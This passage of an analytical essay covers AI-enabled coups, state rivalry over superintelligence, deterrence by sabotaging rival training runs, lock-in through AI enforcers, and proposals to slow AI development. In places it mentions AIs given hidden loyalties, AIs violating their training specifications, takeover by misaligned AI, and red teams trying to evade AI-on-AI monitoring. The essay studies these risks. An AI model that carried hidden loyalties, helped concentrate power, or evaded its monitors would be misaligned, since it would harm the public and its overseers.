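A seizure of power could happen quickly once the technology was ready. Davidson expects that the risk of an AI-enabled coup will probably emerge and be resolved within four years, possibly between two elections. When asked in July 2025 about the next five years, he gave no probability but described a scenario in which AI research is automated after three years, a few people control superintelligence after four, and one of them takes power a year later, in 2030.

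If superintelligence is three to five and a half years away, as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts imply, the United States will hold only one presidential election, the one in 2028, before it arrives. Politicians would still care about the next election, but voters would have few chances to remove someone who was misusing AI.

The ways to seize power wouldn't all become possible at once. An elected leader could use today's AI for surveillance and censorship, and so weaken the checks on executive power years before superintelligence. Giving AI a hidden loyalty would require AI that does most AI research. OpenAI aims to have such AI, working under human supervision, by March 2028. A takeover by robot soldiers would have to wait for factories to build them, unless AI greatly sped up manufacturing.

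If nobody plotted to seize power, people would probably lose influence more slowly. If the amount of AI in the economy doubled every year, the hundredfold increase that cuts labour's share to 19% would take between six and seven years. Governments would then take more time to change their tax systems, and longer still to start neglecting people they no longer relied on. Much of this could therefore happen after superintelligence arrived, unless AI progress was slow. Davidson thinks the slower pace makes the problem less urgent, since people could study it as it developed and use AI to help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident, because people would be losing the means to respond at the same time.

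The two routes could also reinforce each other. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes could more easily ignore their protests, and an ambitious leader would face less resistance. AI could weaken resistance to such a leader even when labour's share of income had only begun to fall, because a president trying to remove the last checks on executive power would need only enough AI to keep the government running if officials walked out.

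## How rivalry between states could turn on a lead in AI

A leader who used AI to take over one country would still have to deal with the others. That country would have a decisive advantage if its lead in AI were large enough to override every rival. Under the demanding definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a state has this advantage only if it can get its way through every kind of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that any lead in AI could achieve this, but rivals might attack first just because they feared it could.

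### What a lead could buy

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. If one state's AI found flaws in a rival's networks faster than the rival could repair them, that state might be able to shut down the rival's communications and weapons at the start of a conflict. Cyberattacks would probably be the earliest military use of a lead, because software doesn't have to be manufactured in a factory.

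New weapons would take longer. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system. Millions of AI researchers might design one quickly, but someone would still have to manufacture it and train an army to use it. The political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that such manufacturing and training involve thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

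A lead in AI could also give a state an advantage through faster economic growth. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first is twice as large after three years and ten times as large after ten. It could then outspend its rival on weapons, chips and everything else. If superintelligence arrives within three to six years, most of this difference would appear only afterwards.

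### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Fearon thinks even superintelligence probably couldn't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Before nuclear weapons, a country usually couldn't destroy an enemy's cities until it had defeated the enemy's army. A nuclear state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of extra warheads haven't helped it stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

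A state could escape this threat only by destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could launch them, or by intercepting every one it launched. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores and hitting them all at about the same time, in an attack that no one can rehearse. If the attack required 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, it would succeed only 37% of the time.

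The defender could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, add decoys, or build missiles that change course at random. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a country from smuggling small bombs into an enemy's cities. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though he finds this fanciful. He also accepts that a lead in AI could decide wars against countries without nuclear weapons, or wars over territory that a nuclear state doesn't consider vital. Drones, for instance, helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

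Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that anyone can predict what superintelligence couldn't do. They compare people who speculate about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison isn't evidence that nuclear deterrence would fail, but Fearon's case depends partly on the defender having time to respond. Submarines and new missiles take years to build, so a defender might not finish its countermeasures in time if its rival's AI made several years' worth of progress in a few months.

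Even an imperfect threat to a nuclear arsenal could be dangerous, because a state that thought its weapons were becoming vulnerable might build more of them or launch sooner in a crisis. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state with a decisive advantage could be almost certain to prevail and still risk losing some of its cities.

### How espionage could erode a lead

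A lead lasts only while rivals can't copy it. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to be a "fast follower". It would let American companies reach top-expert-level AI first, then steal what they had learned and try to put the technology to better use. Attacking those companies would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy the work China wanted to copy.

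Delaney agrees that there may never be a large lead if the follower can keep stealing model weights well into an intelligence explosion, though the follower would still need enough chips to use them. Better security would protect the leader's advantage, but it would also leave rivals with fewer options other than an attack.

### When attacking early would pay

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so two rational governments should prefer to divide what they are disputing. Fearon's 1995 paper *Rationalist explanations for war* gives two main reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. Governments have private information about their own strength and reasons to misrepresent it, and they can't always commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both reasons to superintelligence. AI makes the information problem worse because it is harder to count than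 missiles, so both sides could expect to win.

The commitment problem can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival becomes stronger. Suppose that everything in dispute is worth 1. A state that would win half of it by fighting now, at a cost of 0.15, gets

0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35.

Suppose the state expects a share of 0.35 if it fights early, but only 0.10 if it waits until its rival reaches superintelligence. It then gains 0.25 by fighting early, unless the rival can credibly promise it at least 0.35. The rival would want to make that promise, since it would keep 0.65 and avoid a war. But once it had superintelligence, nothing would force it to give up more than 0.10.

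Patell and Guest give two reasons why the United States would struggle to make such a promise believable. A penalty that looks severe today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. Even if the current government was sincere, it might change its mind once it had so much power, or its successor might not be sincere. To make the promise more believable, they suggest public commitments and rules written into American AI systems that require respect for other countries' sovereignty. Delaney doubts that anything the United States did beforehand could fully bind it once it had that power.

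Weaker reassurance might still be enough, because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the danger. It would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Let *q* be the chance that all of this is true, and *s* the chance that an attack would stop it. If there is no real danger, the state keeps its 0.50 by waiting. An attack costs 0.15 whatever happens, and saves 0.40 only if the danger is real and the attack works. It therefore pays when

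*q* × *s* × 0.40 > 0.15, or *q* × *s* > 37.5%.

If a state gave each of the three beliefs a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, *q* would be 34%, and the state would wait even if an attack were sure to succeed. If it gave each belief a 75% chance, *q* would be 42%, and the state would attack if it thought its chance of success was above 89%.

How much a state would lose by attacking matters just as much. It would presumably lose far more than the 0.40 at stake in a nuclear war, so no degree of certainty would justify starting one. A covert cyberattack that lost it only 0.02 would be worthwhile if *q* × *s* was above 5%. A preventive attack is therefore much more likely to take the form of sabotage than open war, though sabotage might only delay the rival.

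The length and visibility of the period determine whether a state can afford to wait for better evidence. Suppose *q* is 40% and an attack would certainly work. Attacking now yields 0.35, and never attacking yields 0.50 − 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.34. In a long and visible period, the state could instead watch its rival and attack only if the danger proved real. If its share from fighting had slipped from 0.50 to 0.45 by then, waiting would yield

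0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.42.

| Choice | Long, visible period | Short or hidden period |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Never attack | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Wait, and attack only if the danger is real | 0.42 | Too late |

Waiting is the best choice as long as the state can learn the truth in time. If it can't, attacking now becomes slightly better than doing nothing. But secrecy also protects the rival, because an attacker has to find a project to destroy it. If an attack's chance of success fell from 100% to 90%, doing nothing would again be better.

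Real governments may not calculate like this. Rendall and colleagues expect many officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be more likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

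### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, each great power would threaten to disable any rival project that looked like a bid for dominance or might lose control of its AI. An attacking state would start with cyberattacks that spoiled training runs and, if necessary, go on to physical attacks on data centres or their power supplies. If every state expected this response, none would try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such a standoff is already emerging and want governments to make it more stable.

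The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two threats work differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize, *V*\*, would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss from striking, whether or not it works. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must exceed 102 for a strike to be worthwhile when π is 50%, and 910 when π is 10%. If the enemy can reliably retaliate, a first strike is therefore pointless, and both sides can safely wait.

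The paper assumes that the loser of a race to superintelligence couldn't retaliate at all, so waiting would no longer be safe. MAIM therefore relies on stopping the leader before it wins. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, the loser could still retaliate, and each side would have less reason to sabotage the other.

A threat of sabotage deters best if everyone knows what would trigger it. AI takes over AI research gradually, without a clear event like a missile launch to serve as the trigger. Delaney explains that a state could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever taking one step big enough to provoke an attack. An unclear trigger may still deter, though. NATO has never said exactly which Russian aircraft it would shoot down, which probably makes Russia more cautious. A rival could also use a series of small attacks to show the leading state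 what it won't tolerate.

Rivals also have to know what is happening inside a project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, argues that a government is unlikely to trust its intelligence on a rival's AI enough to start a war over it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar argument. A software-driven intelligence explosion would be especially hard to detect, because it could take place in existing data centres. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show whether it is serving customers or training the next model.

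The third main criticism is that sabotage could lead to war. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less provocative, but developers can defend against them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

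*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that this kind of deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. Delaney writes that someone who favoured it might recommend building data centres far from cities and military bases, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would make a missile strike less necessary, but would also make the models easier for criminals and other governments to steal.

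Delaney puts the chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless at 70%. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together,

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%.

These are one researcher's guesses, and the result leaves out cases where sabotage slowed the United States without making it give up. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so it is better to turn that impulse into a stable system. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that preparing would prevent a war.

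### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States shouldn't try to win a race to superintelligence, because it could lose the race or provoke a war, perhaps a nuclear one, and whichever country won could lose control of its AI.

A race could make war more likely even if nobody planned a preventive attack. Governments would put AI into their armed forces faster, which would leave people less time to make decisions in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Competition over AI would also raise the stakes in the existing dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

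Racing would increase the risk of misaligned AI because developers would have less time for safety research and more reason to keep their work secret. The least cautious project could decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 projects aiming at general AI in 37 countries, including several whose leaders dismissed safety concerns, though most of the 72 were presumably far from the frontier.

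Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. Its leaders don't talk or act in public as though they were trying to get there first, and neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit from policies meant to win one. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

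This evidence shows more about what China has said and done than about what it intends. A government with a secret project would also avoid talking about it, and Chinese developers are only months behind, so China could quickly start racing. Still, American officials who act as though China is already racing could give it a reason to start.

The opposing view is that democracies must stay ahead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow development when necessary, use the extra time for safety work, and then negotiate from a position of strength. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also called for a coalition of democracies to secure a clear advantage.

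Rendall and colleagues share the fear of permanent dictatorship but reply that an American monopoly could produce a dictator too. They also think Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China not attacking first and on the American government using its lead to improve safety. A developer with a four-month lead can pause for at most four months before its rival catches up. A pause that long could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, but it would use up the whole lead.

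States may have selfish reasons not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models one case in which both countries would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other would keep going. In another, both consider losing control of AI so dangerous that they put safety first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. So whether states race depends partly on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is. A deal between the United States and China would also need a way to check that both complied.

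### What other states could do

Most countries have no frontier developer and no nuclear weapons, so they would have little protection even if Fearon is right. Britain and France could still threaten retaliation if a superintelligent rival tried to coerce them over something vital. Germany or Brazil would need a protector, and some states might build their own nuclear weapons.

A few countries have leverage through the chip industry. In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage notes that American chip designers depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. These countries could restrict exports, or make them conditional on safety rules and a say in how the leading states use AI. But an export ban wouldn't switch off the chips AI companies already have, so these countries would have much less influence over a software-driven intelligence explosion than over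 a longer period that depended on new factories.

Allies could also ask to join the leader's project. Mueller suggests a multinational project might reassure China even if it excluded China, provided Chinese leaders believed the other partners would restrain America. The partners would have to join early, while the leader still needed their money, electricity or chips.

Other states might turn to sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI projects, because it can't otherwise compete. With more possible culprits, the United States would find it harder to identify the attacker and could retaliate against the wrong country.

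A country can make itself less vulnerable without knowing who will win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster, for example by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Smaller countries could do some of this too, by securing their power grids and government networks and running open-weight models on their own chips. These measures wouldn't stop a superintelligent adversary, but they could make a rival with a smaller lead less dangerous.

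Smaller countries can also contribute to safety research. No state gains if a rival loses control of superintelligence, so the leading states would have good reason to adopt a method that kept AI under control, whichever country developed it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A small country could similarly publish its findings, though it would need access to powerful models to test them.

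## Whether early control would last, and whether it matters who has it

Rulers have always lost power eventually. They die, their heirs want different things, their guards change sides, or a neighbour builds a better weapon. If AI removed most of these causes, whoever held power when superintelligence arrived might keep it indefinitely. Researchers call this lock-in, which means that an arrangement of power or values becomes very hard to reverse.

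In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill defines lock-in as events sharply narrowing the range of long-run outcomes. A locked-in world could still change in many ways. If one country permanently dominated the world, for example, its laws and leaders might change many times, but no other country could take its place.

### Guards that don't age or defect

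MacAskill describes how a dominant government could preserve a constitution for as long as it liked. It would train an AI to enforce the constitution and put that AI in charge of police and armed forces made up of other AI systems and robots. It would store copies of the AI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. The working copies might change as they learned, so the government would regularly reload the original and have it check their decisions. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

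The ruler might not age either. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine might also greatly extend lives, which would give rulers more reason to hold on to power.

All this depends on being able to give an AI an exact goal and keep that goal from changing, which nobody can do yet. An AI that slightly misread the constitution would enforce its misreading just as strictly. A rival state could also destroy or corrupt the system, or the ruler could have a change of heart. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect and give up power, but thinks this is less likely when the dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition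 from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it would not help people living under the regime before then.

### Rules built into successor systems

Constitutions and scriptures last for centuries partly because people can copy them exactly. But their interpreters die, and later interpreters read the same words differently. With AI, a regime could copy the interpreter as well as the text. If each AI helped to train the next, a rule in the first could pass to all its successors, even if nobody had thought hard about it. For example, an AI company has to decide whether its model will help a politician pursue a purely selfish aim, and that choice could become the norm for superintelligent advisers.

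People might pass on their values in the same way. If parents and governments could choose what the next generation would want, a dictator wouldn't need secret police, because the population would approve of the regime. MacAskill also worries that a democracy that chose its successors' values could get stuck with the morality of its time, if moral progress depends on young people growing up with different views from their elders.

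Today's training methods are too crude to make an AI follow a rule permanently. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Daniel Kokotajlo said that AIs often blatantly violate the written specifications their developers train them on. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough chips can also retrain it. A rule would therefore last only as long as someone controlled who could change it, and that control would be hard to maintain with several independent developers.

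### Early claims on resources

A leader could use a temporary advantage to acquire things that keep their value. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest it could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power generation, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or build solar farms on the high seas, where the law is unclear. Their historical example is Russia, which used better military technology to expand its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. It is still powerful largely because of the land it took.

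On Earth, most of these claims depend on governments agreeing to enforce them. A legislature can tax a monopoly or break it up, but it has to act while it is still stronger than the owner. A new technology can also make a hoarded mineral worthless.

Claims in space could be harder to challenge. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss the possibility that SpaceX will give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They ask whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) notes that international law has long described space as "the province of all mankind". One company dominates launches despite that principle.

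MacAskill also considers the possibility that other star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, in which case their first owners might never lose them. This is very speculative. Nobody can send a probe to settle another star system yet, so governments still have time to agree on rules before anyone claims one.

### Growth that keeps a leader ahead

Suppose two countries follow exactly the same path of economic growth, with one of them a year behind. If both grow by a steady 30% a year, the leader's economy is always 1.3 times as large. If growth itself accelerates, the gap widens, as it does between two AI developers on the same path. A simple formula for accelerating growth is

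size = 1 / (*T* − *t*)

where *t* is the date and *T* is the date at which the formula gives an infinite economy. The leader is then 1 + 1/(*T* − *t*) times as large as a follower one year behind. That is 1.1 times ten years before *T*, twice as large one year before, and 13 times as large one month before.

The gap would close again once growth levelled off, so this kind of lead lasts only if the leader uses it while it is large to stop the follower from catching up.

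Hadshar describes a slower route, in which one country or company keeps growing faster than everyone else until it owns more than 99% of the world's resources. No country now earns more than a quarter of world income. A country that started with a quarter and grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would need about 24 years to reach 99%. If its economy doubled every year, it would need fewer than nine. Throughout that time it would have to stop others from copying its technology, and it would presumably buy land, energy and materials from them, which would make them richer.

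### Ten years at a time

A ruler wouldn't need a permanent system at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep itself in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

How well this works depends on whether the risk falls at each step. If every extension had a 90% chance of succeeding, the government would have a 35% chance of completing ten of them and ruling for more than 20,000 years, but no chance of lasting forever. If the chance of failure halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. The best opportunities to remove such a government would therefore come early, when its rule would look most temporary.

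### Which problems can wait

One response is to build superintelligence that does what people want, and then ask it how to fix everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is sensible for some problems. For example, searching for new drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better. They propose that a problem can wait for aligned superintelligence if the problem arises late and the best chance to solve it will still exist once that superintelligence has been built.

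Power could become concentrated before there is a superintelligence to prevent it. A group might seize a country using AI that is well short of superintelligence, and anyone who later wanted to use a superintelligence to restore the balance would have to ask the people who controlled it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, because AI could help seize power more easily if it had willing human helpers already in important positions.

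It also fails on the second, because decisions about who holds office take effect years later. If Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are right, the winner of the 2028 US presidential election would still be in office when superintelligence arrived. Treaties can also take years to negotiate, and an AI adviser can't make every government ratify them faster.

Some problems can be postponed. For example, an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System would put off deciding how to divide the stars until superintelligence could help.

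### Sharing power before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will lead. For example, the United States and China could promise now that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but once one of them has won, it has no selfish reason to share.

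The argument assumes that the first 20% is worth more to a government than the last 20%. A government that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would value the guarantee and the gamble equally, and one that wanted victory for its own sake might prefer the gamble.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the winner of a race gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. Each side cares about the base-10 logarithm of what it has, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A side with probability *p* of winning values the race at 4*p*, the same as a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units. At even odds that is only 100 units, or 1% of the total, so both sides would prefer almost any division to racing.

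| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share the rival would accept | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

In this example, both sides would accept an equal split until one of them had more than a 92% chance of winning, and some deal is possible until one side is certain to win. So the current American lead of a few months doesn't rule out an agreement. But delay leaves less to bargain over. If the odds are even today and will soon move to 90% for one side or the other, the share left to bargain over will fall from 98% to 60%, whichever side gets ahead.

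These results depend heavily on the assumption that each side cares about the logarithm of its resources. If each side cared about the square root instead, it would mind risk less, and the leader would refuse an equal split once its chance of winning passed 70%.

Sharing afterwards is also possible. In the original example, a winner that gave the loser 100 of its 10,000 units would lower its own score from 4 to 3.996 and raise the loser's from 0 to 2. A winner that cared about the loser even 1% as much as itself would willingly do this. But the loser would have no say in the size of the gift, so MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a bargain has to come first.

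A bargain also has to hold once one side could break it without being punished. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and inspect each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. They could also build a joint force, run by AI, to enforce the agreement against either of them. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that something like this could work, but admits that one side might secretly develop the technology it needed to break away. Threats of attack wouldn't necessarily prevent that. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike. An unreliable agreement may still be better than none if neither side gives up much by signing it, but opening data centres to a rival's inspectors could mean giving up a lot.

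Governments could also commit themselves too early. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people didn't know what the vouchers were worth and sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. One precaution is to set a date for review, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did for 30 years later. But whoever is stronger on that date can demand better terms, which gives both sides a reason to race to get ahead before then.

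Leicht thinks proposals about superintelligence won't be politically viable until human-level AI is in wide use, and that most of those written before then will miss the point. If that is right, politicians will start to take power-sharing seriously at about the time they begin to see who is going to win, so the useful period for negotiating could be very short.

Agreements within a country should be easier, because courts can enforce them as long as people obey the courts. Nearly everyone in the United States today, including most of the powerful, would lose if a small group took over the government. But the heads of the leading AI companies already know they might belong to such a group, so they have some idea of who would benefit from the rules they choose.

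### The case that the holder's values matter most

The first developer of a superintelligence has to decide whom the system will obey. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar expect the obvious choice to be the project's own governing board. If the intelligence explosion was large enough and nobody restrained the project in time, that board could become something like a world government without anyone planning it. If the project was run by a company, the chief executive might outwit the board or stop listening to it.

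On this view, the character of the people in charge would affect everything afterwards. MacAskill thinks anyone who became a global dictator would be more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and so more likely to do something terrible. Past dictators are imperfect evidence, since the head of an AI company needs different talents from someone who wins a civil war.

Accountability is probably a better safeguard than good character, because outsiders can check whether a board is able to dismiss its chief executive but not what the chief executive will want after ten years of unlimited power. MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that going from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people matters far more than going from there to one that represents the whole world. The first step multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million,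 and the second multiplies it by about 80. People who would be represented only after the second step might reasonably disagree.

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world. The government of the company's country already has an army, and it can monitor the company and take it over. This makes the government's values more important and the chief executive's somewhat less important.

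### Ten AI minds

The values of whoever holds early control matter much less if the AI doesn't share them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If that argument is right, the outcome would be the same whether an elected government or a reckless billionaire built it.

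Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects one to five companies to lead, each running perhaps a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten distinct minds would then decide almost everything, from what armies of robots do to what people read on their phones. At present nobody decides what those minds value, because nobody knows how to specify it reliably.

Kokotajlo then said that if researchers solved the alignment problem, between one and a hundred people might choose the values that reshaped the world, which he also found terrifying. So his remark supports the second position only while alignment remains unsolved, and supports the first after that.

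The two are connected before then too, because whoever has early control decides how much testing to do and whether to stop when a test goes badly. The second position is strongest if no amount of care would be enough. Many experts are less pessimistic, and put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. If someone accepted that figure and thought early control had a 50% chance of lasting, they would put the chance that who has it matters permanently at about 45% (0.9 × 0.5).

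### Slow enough for politics

If progress takes years and the technology spreads, early control may never become strong enough to last. Competitors could catch up, and governments could deal with each problem as it appeared, using the leverage Leicht expects them to have. Hadshar adds that progress might come to depend less on very large training runs and more on running models for longer on each task, which more companies could afford.

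MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that politics can keep up with a fast transition. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast, so that the 13-day Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course. AI advisers could help leaders think faster, but only if the leaders already trusted them.

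Slow progress isn't enough by itself either. Leaders in Russia, Turkey and Hungary have entrenched themselves at an ordinary pace and without superintelligence. The position holds only if institutions still work and have time to act, and the turmoil Leicht fears could damage those institutions.

### One careful leader

Aschenbrenner argues that an American lead would leave time for safety work, and the case for any single careful leader is the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a close race rewards the least scrupulous and pushes everyone else to lower their standards. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could secure such a lead by sharing benefits with allies and rivals. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says a multinational project might have an even larger lead than an American one, because it could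 pool several countries' resources.

Suppose each of five racing developers has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

A single developer with the same 5% risk would be much safer than the race if there weren't also a chance that it would use its position to take power permanently. If that chance is 20%, the total risk is 24%, about the same as the race. These figures are guesses that nobody can check, and five developers using similar methods wouldn't fail independently. Still, the comparison shows how little mistrust of the leader is needed to cancel out the safety advantage of having only one developer.

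The leader also has to stay careful after it stops feeling threatened, and nobody could easily force it to. The table shows what each of the four positions assumes and what would count against it.

| Position | Alignment | Speed | Reversibility | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holder's values matter most | AI does what its holder wants | Fast enough to outrun courts and rivals | Early control is hard to undo | Followers keep catching up, or advanced AI often disobeys its owners |
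| The holder hardly matters | Fails whoever builds the AI | Fast or slow | Nobody can undo a takeover by AI | Safety tests on one generation correctly predict how much stronger ones behave |
| Politics can correct mistakes | Failures are small enough to survive | Years between major changes | Most mistakes can be undone | AI research speeds up several-fold on a fixed stock of chips, or new laws keep arriving too late |
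| One careful leader is safer | Achievable with extra time | The leader can afford to slow down | The leader will give up power later | A developer gains a clear lead and doesn't slow down, or close rivals agree on safety limits and keep to them |

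## Proposals to slow the period and spread power during it

A careful leader that slows down on its own risks losing its lead, so the most detailed proposal for a slower transition begins with a deal between the United States and China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such a deal year by year, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI would still transform the economy during those ten years, so Axios' *First look* (2026) was a little misleading when it summed up the advice in July as "slow everything down".

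### What the two countries would agree to

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains the four principles of a plan he co-wrote. Governments would ban intelligence explosions, so AI would keep improving but never by years' worth of progress in a few months. Companies would publish how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing, though customers' conversations would stay private. Other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had built since signing it.

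Under the deal, each government would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing, with no global regulator. Other countries with AI projects or important chip factories would join within a year or two.

In the story, the deal starts in 2029 by halting AI development for about six months while inspectors install their equipment. Development then resumes under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at roughly the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo thinks people could still control such systems, which would already be able to do most jobs.

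Researchers would use the pause to work on alignment in stages. First, AIs from different companies would monitor one another while other teams tried to evade the monitoring. Researchers would then redesign the training until they had AIs that were honest as far as anyone could tell. Large numbers of those AIs would look for alignment methods reliable enough for superintelligence. In the story, they succeed in about 2040 and the governments let AI progress speed up again, but the pause would have continued if they had failed.

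Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains why the plan doesn't aim for a longer delay. Arms agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A secret project with few chips might also reach superintelligence after a decade or more. And as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI will need less and less hardware, until inspectors can no longer find everyone who could build it.

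### How each side would check the other

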